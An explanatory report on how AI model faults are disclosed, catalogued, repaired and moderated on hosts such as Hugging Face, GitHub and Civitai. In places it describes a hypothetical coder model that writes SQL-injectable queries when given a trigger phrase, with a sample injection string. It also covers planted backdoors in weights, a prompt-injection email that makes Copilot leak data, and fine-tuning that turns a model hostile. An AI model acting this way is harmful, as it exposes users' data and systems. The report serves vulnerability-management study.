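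More than 530 organisations could assign CVE identifiers in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. Many are suppliers that assign them for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the supplier gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the Program decides whether the flaw qualifies and can have another organisation assign the identifier.

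### Loaders, accompanying files and learned behaviour

How much of this routine applies to a model depends on where the fault is.

| Where the fault is | Example | Can it get a CVE? | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that loads or runs the model | The flaw in PyTorch's loader | Yes | A new version of the software |
| Files beside the weights | A Python file that handles its input carelessly | Yes, but not if the file is simply malware | An edit to the file, or its removal |
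| Learned behaviour | Insecure code in answer to certain requests | Disputed, except perhaps for planted backdoors | Further training and a new set of weights |

The first two can be hard to tell apart. In CVE-2024-34359, llama-cpp-python, a library for running quantised models, filled in chat templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could run code. The identifier was assigned to the library, and a single repair there protected its users from every such template, whereas correcting one model's template would have left attackers free to write another.

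The CVE catalogue does not cover malware. Under the CVE Program's rules, "General purpose deliberately malicious code MUST NOT be determined to be a Vulnerability". The fake OpenAI privacy filter on Hugging Face was malware of this kind, so users needed to delete it rather than wait for a repaired version. Security companies keep separate lists of malware. Mend, for example, gives malicious packages its own identifiers, according to its documentation page *Risks in AI Models*.

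The rules do, however, allow a CVE for a legitimate product that somebody has tampered with, such as the backdoored versions of xz (CVE-2024-3094). Presumably, a sound model repository could also get one if an intruder added a malicious file to it.

### Reporting a fault that the model has learned

Suppose a company called Fernhill publishes Fernhill Coder, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights that writes programs. A security researcher notices that its database queries are usually safe, but often not when the request includes the words "just for an internal tool". Asked for a page that searches a staff list, the model then writes this:

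`query = "SELECT * FROM staff WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

The line pastes the visitor's input into the database command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and gets the whole staff list. A safe program sends the name separately, so the database never runs it as part of the command.

The researcher makes 200 requests with the phrase and 200 without it. The model writes the unsafe form 70 times with the phrase and 4 times without it. This behaviour could have arisen without anyone planting it, because Fernhill's training data may include many carelessly written internal tools.

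A researcher who finds a fault in a model first has to find someone to tell. Every model on Hugging Face can have a discussion page, but anyone can read what is posted there. Hugging Face also has a security address, which is better suited to flaws in its own site and software. Its staff could forward the report or put a warning on the model's page, but they didn't train the model and can't be expected to retrain it.

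Developers offer different ways to report faults. Nvidia accepts reports of security flaws in any of its products through a form and an email address. Meta's terms for Llama list separate contacts for problems with the model, risky outputs, security bugs and breaches of the licence, though the contact for model problems is a public GitHub page. Many other publishers are individuals known only by a username.

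A report sent to a private contact may also reach the wrong staff. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, notes that most companies' disclosure programmes treat AI services like any other service and have no categories for AI-specific failures. An employee who normally looks for stolen passwords might close Fernhill's case as a complaint about quality.

Bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, have favoured conventional software flaws. Huntr, run by the security company Protect AI, has paid for reports of flaws in open-source AI libraries and of model files that can run code when opened. When OpenAI started its bounty programme in 2023, it excluded the content of its models' answers. In August 2025 it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding unknown harmful behaviour in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, but only through a contest that lasted a few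 weeks.

### Confirming the report

Maintainers check a reported flaw in a software library by running the finder's example. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so Fernhill has to compare rates. The difference here is far too large to be chance, but Fernhill must also use the same weights, chat template and settings as the researcher. If the researcher tested a redistributor's quantised copy, Fernhill has to check whether its own version behaves the same way. A useful report would therefore give the commit hash, the settings and all 400 requests.

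Fernhill must then decide whether the behaviour is a fault. A program has a specification, or at least a purpose that users agree on, while a language model will attempt almost any task. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a separate procedure for "flaws" in models, since these include harms unrelated to security. The developer would state in an extended model card what the model is for and how it should behave, and a finder could report any departure from this. An independent panel would settle disputes.

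The proposal would give finders a definite standard to cite, but it would also give developers a reason to promise little. The unsafe queries would clearly count as a flaw if Fernhill's card described the model as suitable for production software. But if the card said only that users should check all output, Fernhill could reply that the model works as described.

### Whether a model can have a CVE

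The CVE Program's rules forbid authorities from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as an example. A fault in Fernhill Coder could therefore qualify if it meets the definition of a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a product that an attacker can use to reveal or alter data or to disable a system.

The visitor who steals the staff list attacks a website, and Fernhill Coder only wrote the website's code. An authority could decide that the vulnerability is in the website. But the rules advise against assigning CVEs to products that were never publicly available, and a company's internal tools rarely are. So the fault could produce thousands of insecure programs without any entry in the CVE catalogue.

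Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to model weights. Nvidia would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. Its answer to both is nearly always no. It reasons that any model can memorise training data or give wrong answers to cleverly altered inputs, so separate entries for each model would repeat the same information. Nvidia compares a model to a database that an attacker reaches through an insecure website, where the website needs repair because the database is working as designed.

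The comparison fits a chatbot that somebody tricks into revealing information, but it fits Fernhill Coder poorly. Fernhill's fault is specific to one model, and users who knew about it could avoid the phrase or change models. A compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, is a closer comparison. CVE-2023-4039 covers the GCC compiler, which omitted a protection against memory attacks from some programs it built for Arm chips. GCC's developers objected that the compiler itself was not vulnerable, and the catalogue entry records their objection. Fernhill's fault might well get a similar disputed entry. Nvidia also has an interest in the outcome, since it publishes many models and would have to deal with the entries.

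Planted backdoors are a partial exception. Nvidia accepts that weights with a deliberate backdoor may deserve a CVE, although it thinks checks on where a model came from will often work better. The CVE Program's rule on tampered products also supports assigning one. Fernhill's fault would therefore have a stronger claim to an identifier if it came from sabotage than if it came from carelessness with training data. Users would face the same danger either way, and both they and Fernhill might be unable to tell which had happened.

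The Program's members have struggled to agree on when to assign a CVE. When its AI working group asked them, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January. By October the group had drafted a playbook, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). It covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and flaws in how model files are loaded. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models.

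CVE entries for prompt injection reflect this view. In CVE-2025-32711, for instance, a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data. Microsoft could fix the assistant's handling of emails and links on its own servers, without asking customers to replace a model.

Others would prefer a separate catalogue for AI. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities, arguing that the CVE system and related systems suit static flaws in code rather than faults in behaviour or training data. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours bringing standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE Program instead. A separate database could accept Fernhill's fault without an argument about definitions. But companies' security tools already read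 the CVE catalogue, and a new database would help few users until those tools read it too.

Since then, AI has also added to the Program's ordinary work by finding flaws in code. The CVE Program (2026) reports that participants at a July 2026 forum, for which more than 700 people had registered, complained of duplicate reports, invented flaws and overworked volunteer maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have temporary authority to assign CVEs in a pilot for flaws found with AI. The labs must first notify the supplier of the affected product. The pilot helps with flaws in loaders but does not settle the status of learned faults.

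### Coordinating reports about AI

Others besides Fernhill may need the researcher's report. Some companies may have built products on its model, and more people may get the model from redistributors than from Fernhill's own page. In software, when a case involves many suppliers, CERT/CC brings them and the finder together on a platform called VINCE, where they can discuss the flaw in private.

The Software Engineering Institute, the centre's parent, asked in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVEs. In November 2023 the institute set up a team for AI security incidents, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* describes as the first of its kind.

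CERT/CC's best-known AI cases of 2024 were fairly conventional. In one, a program could read data that another had left in the memory of some graphics chips, including parts of a language model's answers. CERT/CC coordinated the announcement among several chip makers. The other concerned code in the Lambda layers of Keras models, and CERT/CC advised users to move to Keras 2.13 or later. Coordinated disclosure worked in both cases because the faults were in products with known suppliers, who could issue fixes or advice. The cases provide little evidence of how it would work for a fault in weights.

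In 2025 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a scheme for AI flaws of every kind. It has three parts:

- a standard report form, which covers the affected system and version, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it could harm
- disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept more than security flaws and give researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue them or close their accounts for good-faith testing
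- a coordination centre that passes each report to all the developers and other companies it might concern

The safe harbour matters most for closed models, because the company can see a researcher's requests and cut off access. Researchers who test downloaded weights on their own computers cannot be cut off this way, although the model's licence may still forbid certain experiments. The coordination centre matters more for open weights, because the people who hold copies have no common supplier to tell them about faults.

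Such a service now exists. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a system that takes reports of AI flaws and connects to VINCE. Specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI team review the reports that reach VINCE and, if they see a need, arrange disclosure with developers, vendors and companies that build the model into products. Fernhill's researcher could therefore turn to this service if Fernhill didn't answer. The specialists can ask other parties to act, but they still need someone who is able and willing to change the weights.

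### Repairing learned behaviour

A programmer would repair the staff search page by rewriting one line of code, but Fernhill's model has no such line, and every option for repairing it has a drawback.

- It can write a few thousand requests that mention internal tools, pair them with safe answers, and fine-tune the model on them. This is cheap, but it may change other behaviour.
- It can remove careless code from the training data and train the model again from the beginning. This deals with the probable cause, but it costs as much as the original training and produces a different model.
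- It can publish the correction as an adapter. The download is small, but users must add it to the right version of the weights, and may leave it out.
- It can advise users to run a program that checks generated code for unsafe queries. This works at once and for any model, but only for users who follow the advice.

Fine-tuning is the most likely choice, and it can have surprising side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The result shows that narrow training on code can affect a model's behaviour in general, though it doesn't show that training on safe code makes a model hostile. Fernhill would have to rerun all its tests, including those for languages and tasks that the repair didn't target.

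It would also be hard to show that the repair worked. With code, a maintainer can often prove that a corrected line no longer accepts the attack. But if Fernhill makes 200 more requests with the phrase and sees no unsafe query, the true rate of unsafe queries could still be as high as 1.5%, by the calculation used for the 10,000 questions in the previous section. The model might also have learned to be careful only about the exact phrase, and still write unsafe queries when a request describes the tool as "only for our own staff".

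Some faults aren't worth repairing by releasing a new version. Fernhill's users want safe code, so they have a reason to install the new version. If the fault were that the model explained how to make a weapon, the people most interested in the explanation would keep the old version.

### Advisories and updates

An advisory has to tell users which versions are affected. Model publishers can mark a version with a tag such as "v1.0", but they seldom do. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200,000 commits from over 50,000 models on Hugging Face and found only about 1,200 releases, roughly one for every 40 models. The releases often included changes to documentation. For most models, an advisory would have to identify versions by commit hash or date, and few users know which commit they downloaded.

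A repair also has to reach every site that hosts the model. Developers often keep the training code on GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face, and updates to one can fail to reach the other. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues compared the commits on both sites for 325 families of language models with 904 variants in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream GitHub repository* (2025). Changes on GitHub took 15.82 days on average to appear on Hugging Face, and some improvements never did. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of the families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and one site often became inactive while work continued on the other.

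The developer of an Indonesian language model created its Hugging Face repository in June 2020 and didn't update it until late September, but updated the GitHub version repeatedly in July and August. Only a few of those updates reached the Hugging Face copy when work on it resumed. Ajibode and colleagues measured when changes happened on each site but didn't trace individual fixes, so they regard their figures as a lower limit on the true gap between the two sites.

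Somebody then has to update the software that uses the model. Automatic alerts depend on lists of dependencies, which most projects keep for libraries but not for models. A model's name usually appears in the code, in a command such as `from_pretrained("fernhill/coder")`. For *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) had to search GitHub for such commands to find projects that use models. An alert service for models would have to do the same, and it would miss names that a program reads from a settings file or builds as it runs.

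The search yielded 323 open-source projects with 4,988 releases between them. The projects changed the models they used in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, or 14%. They changed their libraries about three times as often. Projects also tended to add new models without removing old ones, so the number in use grew over time.

Developers who explained these changes mostly wanted new functions. The other main reasons were insufficient testing, pressure to improve performance, changes by the model's developer and gaps in the handling of data. Some developers added a second model just to check the first. Security was not among the main reasons, although earlier research that Banyongrakkul and colleagues review lists it among the usual reasons for replacing a library. Their sample contains only open-source projects, and companies with security staff may react faster. But Fernhill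 shouldn't expect most of its users to install a repaired model soon, or at all.

Updating a model takes more work than updating a software library. Users have to download another 14 GB, which takes about 19 minutes at 100 megabits a second, and then test whether their prompts still work. Users who always load the latest version get the repair automatically, but they get no warning of its side effects.

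### Derivatives that keep the fault

By the time Fernhill publishes its repair, other people may have made hundreds of derivatives from the old weights. Fernhill can't tell which have the fault without testing each one. A quantised copy almost certainly has it. A fine-tune may have lost it, kept it or made it worse, depending on the examples its maker used. A merge contains only a share of Fernhill's weights, so it may or may not have the fault.

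The CVE Program's rules offer no easy way to list models that inherit a fault from a common parent. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one CVE; otherwise they should get separate ones. A fine-tuned model has the same architecture as its parent, but nearly all its weights may be slightly different. An authority could reasonably issue one identifier for Fernhill's entire family tree or a new one for every affected branch. A single identifier would raise false alarms about derivatives that no longer have the fault, while separate identifiers could mean hundreds of entries.

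Tracing inherited flaws is difficult even for ordinary software. Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat told the July 2026 forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it. CVE records also lack fields for this kind of inheritance, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. The program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot that let selected suppliers add to an existing record how the flaw affects their own products, and says a formal review was planned for August. If weights could have CVEs, makers of derivative models could report their test results in such a record. But they would first need to know that their model descends from Fernhill's, and the family trees on Hugging Face have gaps.

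The work needed to repair a derivative depends on how its maker produced it. A redistributor can quantise the repaired weights in minutes. Someone who merged two models can repeat the merge if they kept the settings. The maker of a fine-tune must retrain from the repaired base, which requires the original examples and a rented chip, then check that the result is as good as before. People who use an adapter made for the old weights have a reason to stay with the faulty base.

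There is a shortcut that resembles a software patch. Fernhill's repair changed each weight by some amount, and the maker of a fine-tune can apply the same change to their own model:

new derivative = old derivative + (repaired base − old base)

If the repair lowered a certain weight from 0.50 to 0.47, and the same weight is 0.62 in the derivative, the derivative's maker lowers it by the same 0.03, to 0.59. The calculation takes minutes on an ordinary computer and needs no training data, but it requires an unquantised derivative with the same architecture. It may not remove the fault, because fine-tuning may have changed other weights that interact with this one. The maker still has to test the result for the unsafe queries and check that the model does what it is supposed to do.

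All of these repairs require an author who is still active. Someone who published a fine-tune two years ago and no longer uses the account won't test or rebuild the model, and apart from the author, only the host can replace the files in that repository.

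## How hosts decide what to remove

A host can stop serving a faulty model even if its author has disappeared. Hosts must also decide whether to remove models that work as their authors intended but that somebody considers harmful or unlawful. Social networks have made such decisions about posts for years, and model hosts have borrowed many of their rules, although those rules fit weights badly.

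### Content and tools

Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue in *Moderating model marketplaces* that models are hard to moderate because they are tools that can also contain content. A moderator can look at a photograph that someone has complained about, but a model's content appears only in response to the right prompt. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J, an open-weight language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. They argue that if a simple prompt makes a model reproduce a copyrighted chapter, hosting the model is much like hosting the chapter in a compressed file. But the moderator would have to know the prompt, and the host has often never seen the training data.

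A model can also produce things that never appeared in that form in its training data, such as a singer's voice with new words, a new picture in an illustrator's style, or a biography that combines facts from separate web pages. Social networks catch many forbidden pictures by comparing the hashes of uploads with those of known files, but that method can't find pictures that a model has yet to generate.

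A rule for content also says little about what people may do with a tool. Suppose someone uploads a model that can imitate any voice after hearing ten seconds of it. People who are losing their speech could use it to keep their own voice, and fraudsters could use it to impersonate relatives on the phone. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a host could consider:

- The intended use, as the title and model card present it. This is cheap to check, but a dishonest author can describe the model as an aid for patients.
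- Actual misuse. The evidence is usually somewhere other than the host's site, and it arrives after people have downloaded the model.
- Likely use, given what the model can do. The host would have to test the model and predict how people will behave, and it might remove a tool that most people use harmlessly.

The voice model passes the first test but might fail the other two, so a host needs to decide which test it is applying. Hugging Face's rules have never fully specified this.

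### Hugging Face's rules since 2021

Hugging Face began hosting models without any public terms of service. Its first terms, dated 31 May 2021, banned misleading and unlawful content. Their only sentence on removal let the company remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it had a concern, without specifying what would cause concern.

In August 2022 the company published a content policy that distinguished "human" content, such as comments, from "technical" content, such as models and datasets. The policy set clear guidelines for comments. For models, the company invited feedback in a public discussion but stated no principles for judging them.

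Hugging Face's new policy in June 2023 dropped the distinction and applied one list of restrictions to everything. As Gorwa and Veale note, some restrictions depended on purpose, such as the one on code "designed to" damage a computer, and others on effects, such as the one on content that "harms others". Many covered content that "promotes" something, which could refer to purpose or effect. The list also covered gambling, plagiarism and breaches of "an applicable License". In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face acknowledged that the risks of models take more analysis than those of static content, and named consent as a core value.

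The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last captured it in October 2026. The table takes its wording from ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* and adds what a moderator would have to find out about a model.

| Category | Wording | What the moderator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Content that harms individuals or groups" | Whether somebody has used the model to cause harm, or whether the possibility is enough |
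| Sexual content | "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent" | Whether the people in the training pictures agreed, which the weights don't show |
| Minors | "any sexual Content involving minors" | Whether the model can make such pictures, which may be illegal to test |
| Terrorism and violence | "Content that glorifies violence, suffering, or humiliation" | Whether an answer on request counts, or only a model built to give such answers |
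| Intellectual property | "infringes the intellectual property rights of a third party" | Whether the model can reproduce a work or has only learned its style |

As quoted there, the last category no longer mentions licences. The policy also requires users to take steps before uploading a model to minimise the risk of people using it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas describes this duty in one place as general and in another as applying to Australian users.

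Hugging Face has kept most of its original discretion. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, it may also moderate types of content outside the list "in response to evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning". This lets the company respond to unforeseen dangers, but an uploader who has checked a model against every category still can't be sure it will stay up.

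### From a report to a removal

Suppose a user publishes a model that imitates the voice of a well-known radio presenter, along with a demo that reads aloud what visitors type. A listener who objects can choose "Report the repository" from a menu, pick a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, not working, or other) and describe the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion on the model's page.

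Public reporting suits a complaint about a missing warning better than one about sexual recordings in a presenter's voice, because a public report would tell more people where to find the model. Copyright owners can email their notices instead.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* and the current policy describe several measures that staff can then choose from. Deletion is the most severe, and the table shows how restrictive each measure is.

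| Measure | What visitors notice | Who can still download the weights from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Warning added to the page | A notice about the model's content or limits | Anyone |
| Lower ranking | The model no longer appears in trending lists | Anyone who finds the page |
| Demo disabled | They can't try the model in a browser | Anyone |
| Gated access | They must log in and accept terms or await approval | Anyone the publisher admits |
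| Repository made private | The page disappears from public view | The owner and people the owner admits |
| Repository disabled | The page may remain, without working downloads | Nobody |
| Repository deleted | The page, files and discussion are gone | Nobody |

Disabling the demo would stop a listener from casually making the presenter say something, but it would hardly delay a fraudster who knows how to run a model. Gorwa and Veale suggest that gating may amount to "friction theatre" because applicants are not verified. Staff need not try the milder measures first, since clear violations are subject to immediate action under the policy. The company can also suspend or close an account.

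An author who disagrees with a decision by Hugging Face can complain to the company by email. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face promises a response but sets no deadline for resolving the complaint. If the response doesn't satisfy the author, they can take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith.

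Copyright disputes follow a separate procedure, in which the uploader can send a counter-notification. If it meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face informs the complainant, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action. US copyright law requires a counter-notification to identify its sender, so an anonymous satirist may prefer to lose the model, even with a good case for keeping it.

### GPT-4chan

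The first well-known dispute at Hugging Face came before most of these rules. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, released a video about a model he had nicknamed GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, a notorious gathering place for the far right. In what he described as a prank, he had a chatbot use the model to write more than 30,000 anonymous posts on the board.

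Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face, where visitors could try the model in a demo. One graduate student gave it harmless tweets to continue. In the first of four attempts, one reply was a single racist slur. In the third, the model turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

Three days after the upload, Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on the model's discussion page that he did not support the experiment. But he was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added clearer warnings and switched off the demo and one-click deployment. These conditions would have deterred casual visitors while leaving the weights available to researchers.

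The staff later blocked all access to the model. One employee explained that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would restrict the model to research use. An anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool".

The user had a point, because researchers could use GPT-4chan to study toxic speech or build programs that detect it. The staff's explanation would also require Hugging Face to block nearly everything it hosts, since no licence or gate can restrict any downloaded model to research.

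A better argument for the block was that the model had few research uses, it produced abuse even from harmless prompts, and Kilcher had already deployed it on a public forum. Hugging Face therefore had evidence of what the model did in practice, which hosts seldom have so soon after an upload. It had no written standard for weighing that evidence, but it left the model's page and discussion online, where outsiders could examine the decision.

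### The Xi Jinping singing models

Hugging Face explained less when it removed models that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. It took down one in 2022 and two more in 2023, called XiJinPing_Singing and WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4. The second name refers to the cartoon bear that Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi. The 2023 models apparently let users make recordings of Xi singing whatever they liked. Their publisher built them with so-vits-svc, a free program that converts one singing voice into another.

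Hugging Face's staff removed XiJinPing_Singing, citing the program's licence, which forbids "illegal activities, as well as religious and political activities". According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, the co-founder who removed one of the models also said that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. The outlet found that the site still hosted similar singing models of Joe Biden, then the US president.

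Hugging Face enforced a ban on political activity that was in the licence but not in its own rules. Publishers can attach almost any conditions to a model, so a host that enforces them all will enforce rules it would never write itself. The licence of Baichuan 2, a language model from China, forbids users to break Chinese law. If Hugging Face enforced that clause everywhere, it could remove a French student's derivative model for generating insults about a Chinese official.

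It is also unclear who wanted the models removed. Hugging Face at first redacted parts of the request it received on 22 August 2023. After journalists reported on an early version of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company disclosed more and said the rightsholder had made the request. In its log, the company now lists so-vits-svc as the sender. The log also has an entry dated 24 October 2023 for the Winnie-the-Pooh model, but Gorwa and Veale report that no request accompanied that removal.

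There are at least three possible explanations for the removal of the Xi models. The developers of so-vits-svc may have disliked this use of their program, or they may have feared trouble with the Chinese authorities. Hugging Face may have wanted to please the Chinese government, which had blocked its site in China. The different treatment of Xi and Biden doesn't show which explanation is right, because a host that acts only on complaints would also leave the Biden models up if nobody complained. No published document shows a government request, though the developers could have received one privately.

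GitHub's handling of a similar request in January 2021 is easier to follow. The Beijing Network Industry Association asked it to remove programs that synthesised Xi's speech, saying they harmed China's "national honor and interest". GitHub published the letter. It apparently refused to remove the programs worldwide, since Gorwa and Veale could still open many of the listed repositories from Europe more than two years later.

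### The public log of takedown notices

Hugging Face publishes its log as a dataset on its own site. A copy from November 2025 contains 15 notices, five each from 2022, 2023 and 2024, with the last dated 4 July 2024.

| Type of sender | Senders | Notices |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of AI models or software | so-vits-svc (3), Stability AI (2), Meta, NovelAI, Silero, Suno | 9 |
| Publishers and other rights holders | Danish Rights Alliance (2), The New York Times, The Pokémon Company | 4 |
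| Government | The US military's Defense Innovation Unit | 1 |
| Apparently an individual | dyoudim | 1 |

AI developers sent most of the notices, and some of them publish weights themselves. Meta's notice from March 2023, for instance, concerns the leaked LLaMA weights. If the log is representative, developers who want to control their own products have used the procedure more than people harmed by a model. But the log gives only the date, the sender and a file name, so readers have to open each notice to learn what the sender requested. The log doesn't record what Hugging Face did in response.

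The log also covers only notices from outside, so it omits the GPT-4chan decision, which Hugging Face made itself. It doesn't list users' reports, added warnings, lowered rankings or appeals either. It shows no notices for the 16 months after July 2024. A site with well over a million models probably received some in that time, so the company may have stopped updating the log.

GitHub publishes the full text of the copyright notices and government requests it receives, along with data on reinstatements, which it grants when a user removes the offending material or wins an appeal. Outsiders can therefore check some of its behaviour. Gorwa and Veale searched the notices and found more than 40 cases between June 2021 and September 2023 in which GitHub had offered to connect a developer with legal help before taking down a repository. Hugging Face's log contains far too little information for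 such a count.

In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads videos, claiming that it bypassed copy protection. GitHub complied, then restored the program after public protest and legal advice that it did not bypass copy protection. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. Even GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had at first misjudged what a piece of readable code did, and model weights are much harder to assess.

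### GitHub's rules for dual-use tools

GitHub has long hosted dual-use tools, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. One is Metasploit, a collection of working attacks that security staff use to test their own systems. One of those attacks, EternalBlue, also helped spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

In March 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email server software. Microsoft had released a fix, and hackers were already exploiting the flaws. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and many of them protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then proposed to ban malware that supported "ongoing and active attacks". After public comments it adopted a narrower rule against using GitHub's servers to deliver malware during an attack.

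The narrower rule lets researchers share dangerous code but bars attackers from using the host to deliver it. It would be less effective for model weights, because an attacker needs to download them only once.

GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans AI projects that are "designed for" or encourage the making of child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. To judge a project's purpose, moderators consider how the author configured and marketed it, what its documentation and links contain, and what kind of support the maintainers give. A "for research only" label therefore doesn't exempt a project by itself.

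GitHub made a similar distinction before it had this rule. In 2018 it apparently limited a popular face-swapping program, which people could use for comedy as well as abuse, to logged-in users, and it lifted the limit the next year. In 2019 it swiftly disabled copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into nudes and had hardly any purpose besides abuse.

### Civitai's rules for pictures and people

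Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff told users that they had copied the terms of service from a standard text and that "none of us are lawyers". That December, after the illustrator SamDoesArts complained about a model that imitated his style, the company emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation.

In mid-2023 Civitai published much more detailed rules. The rules banned depictions of sexual violence and child abuse, and allowed models of real people only for pictures that were not sexual or suggestive. They also set a clothing standard, a "conservative high school dress code". Software from Amazon tagged every uploaded picture. If a model's page marked it as representing a real person or a minor, a human moderator reviewed new pictures made with it before they appeared on the site. This review depended on uploaders marking their own models, which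 those with bad intentions were unlikely to do.

In November 2023 Civitai extended its rules to pictures that users generated on the site, whether or not they posted them. But someone could still download a permitted model of an actress, combine it with a pornographic model and generate the forbidden pictures on their own computer.

In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on all models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors. Moderators only need to recognise the person, so they can apply the ban without predicting what anyone will do with a model. But the ban also excludes models used for portraits and political satire.

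### Stricter removal or restraint

Critics want Hugging Face to remove more models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models whose creators labelled them, in the file names, as tools for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities. It argues that these models plainly violate the site's ban on sexual content made without consent. The defence that a model is a neutral tool is weak here, because the creators stated the purpose. Hugging Face would only need to enforce its existing rule to remove them.

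Gorwa and Veale suggest that hosts could find such models themselves by searching model cards for certain words, training classifiers to flag suspicious repositories, and hiring staff to look for problems. Hugging Face has preferred to let authors and users resolve their conflicts, "intervening only when necessary". That approach fails when a model's author and users agree and the person it depicts does not know the site exists.

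The case for leaving a model up is stronger when its purpose is less obvious. Researchers need toxic models to build filters and attack tools to test defences, and a host with a small staff will misjudge some of both. Removing models under vague rules also makes it easier for governments to censor them. An official who wants to suppress satire can ask the host to enforce a licence clause or a rule against impersonation, without mentioning politics.

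Hugging Face's emphasis on consent makes this problem worse. If the company required consent for every imitation, it would protect an actress from a pornographic model, but also a head of government from a comic song. GitHub's policy avoids this by requiring consent only for sexually explicit media. That rule would have allowed the Xi Jinping models but not the celebrity models in Transformer's article. A host can therefore be strict about a specific harm without taking the power to remove whatever the people being imitated dislike.

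Wording alone won't settle disputes about general-purpose models. For these, Gorwa and Veale propose "evidence packs", standard forms listing what a complainant should submit, such as proof of what a model can do or of its misuse elsewhere. They also want hosts to recognise only a pre-approved list of licences whose terms they could realistically enforce. Such a list would probably have excluded the so-vits-svc ban on political activity. The forms would make complaints easier to compare, but hosts would still need people who can repeat the tests, and Gorwa and Veale doubt that the smaller companies can afford to do this work alone.

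## How well the removal rules are enforced

Hugging Face publishes too little about its removals for outsiders to work out what share of forbidden models it catches. Researchers have instead counted models that were still online, mainly image models that imitate real people and language models that don't refuse harmful requests. Hosts often left forbidden image models up until someone outside the company complained. It is less clear that any rule forbids the language models.

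### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports the largest count of image models, based on Civitai's own tags. Uploaders tag their models with searchable terms, and "Celebrity" marks a model that depicts a real person. The researchers found 34,439 models with this tag up to December 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since Civitai opened in November 2022. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of the models in December 2024 alone.

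Four-fifths of these models were LoRA adapters, which a hobbyist can train on a home computer in minutes from about 20 pictures of a person. The subjects therefore don't have to be famous, and one person described as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The tag doesn't show what people do with a model. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures and instead looked for hints in the tags and descriptions. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the models and "nude" on only 77 of them. Civitai already banned sexual pictures of real people at the time, so uploaders had a reason to avoid plainer words. Some still wrote in their descriptions that the training pictures were pornographic. Nobody knows what share of the downloads led to sexual deepfakes.

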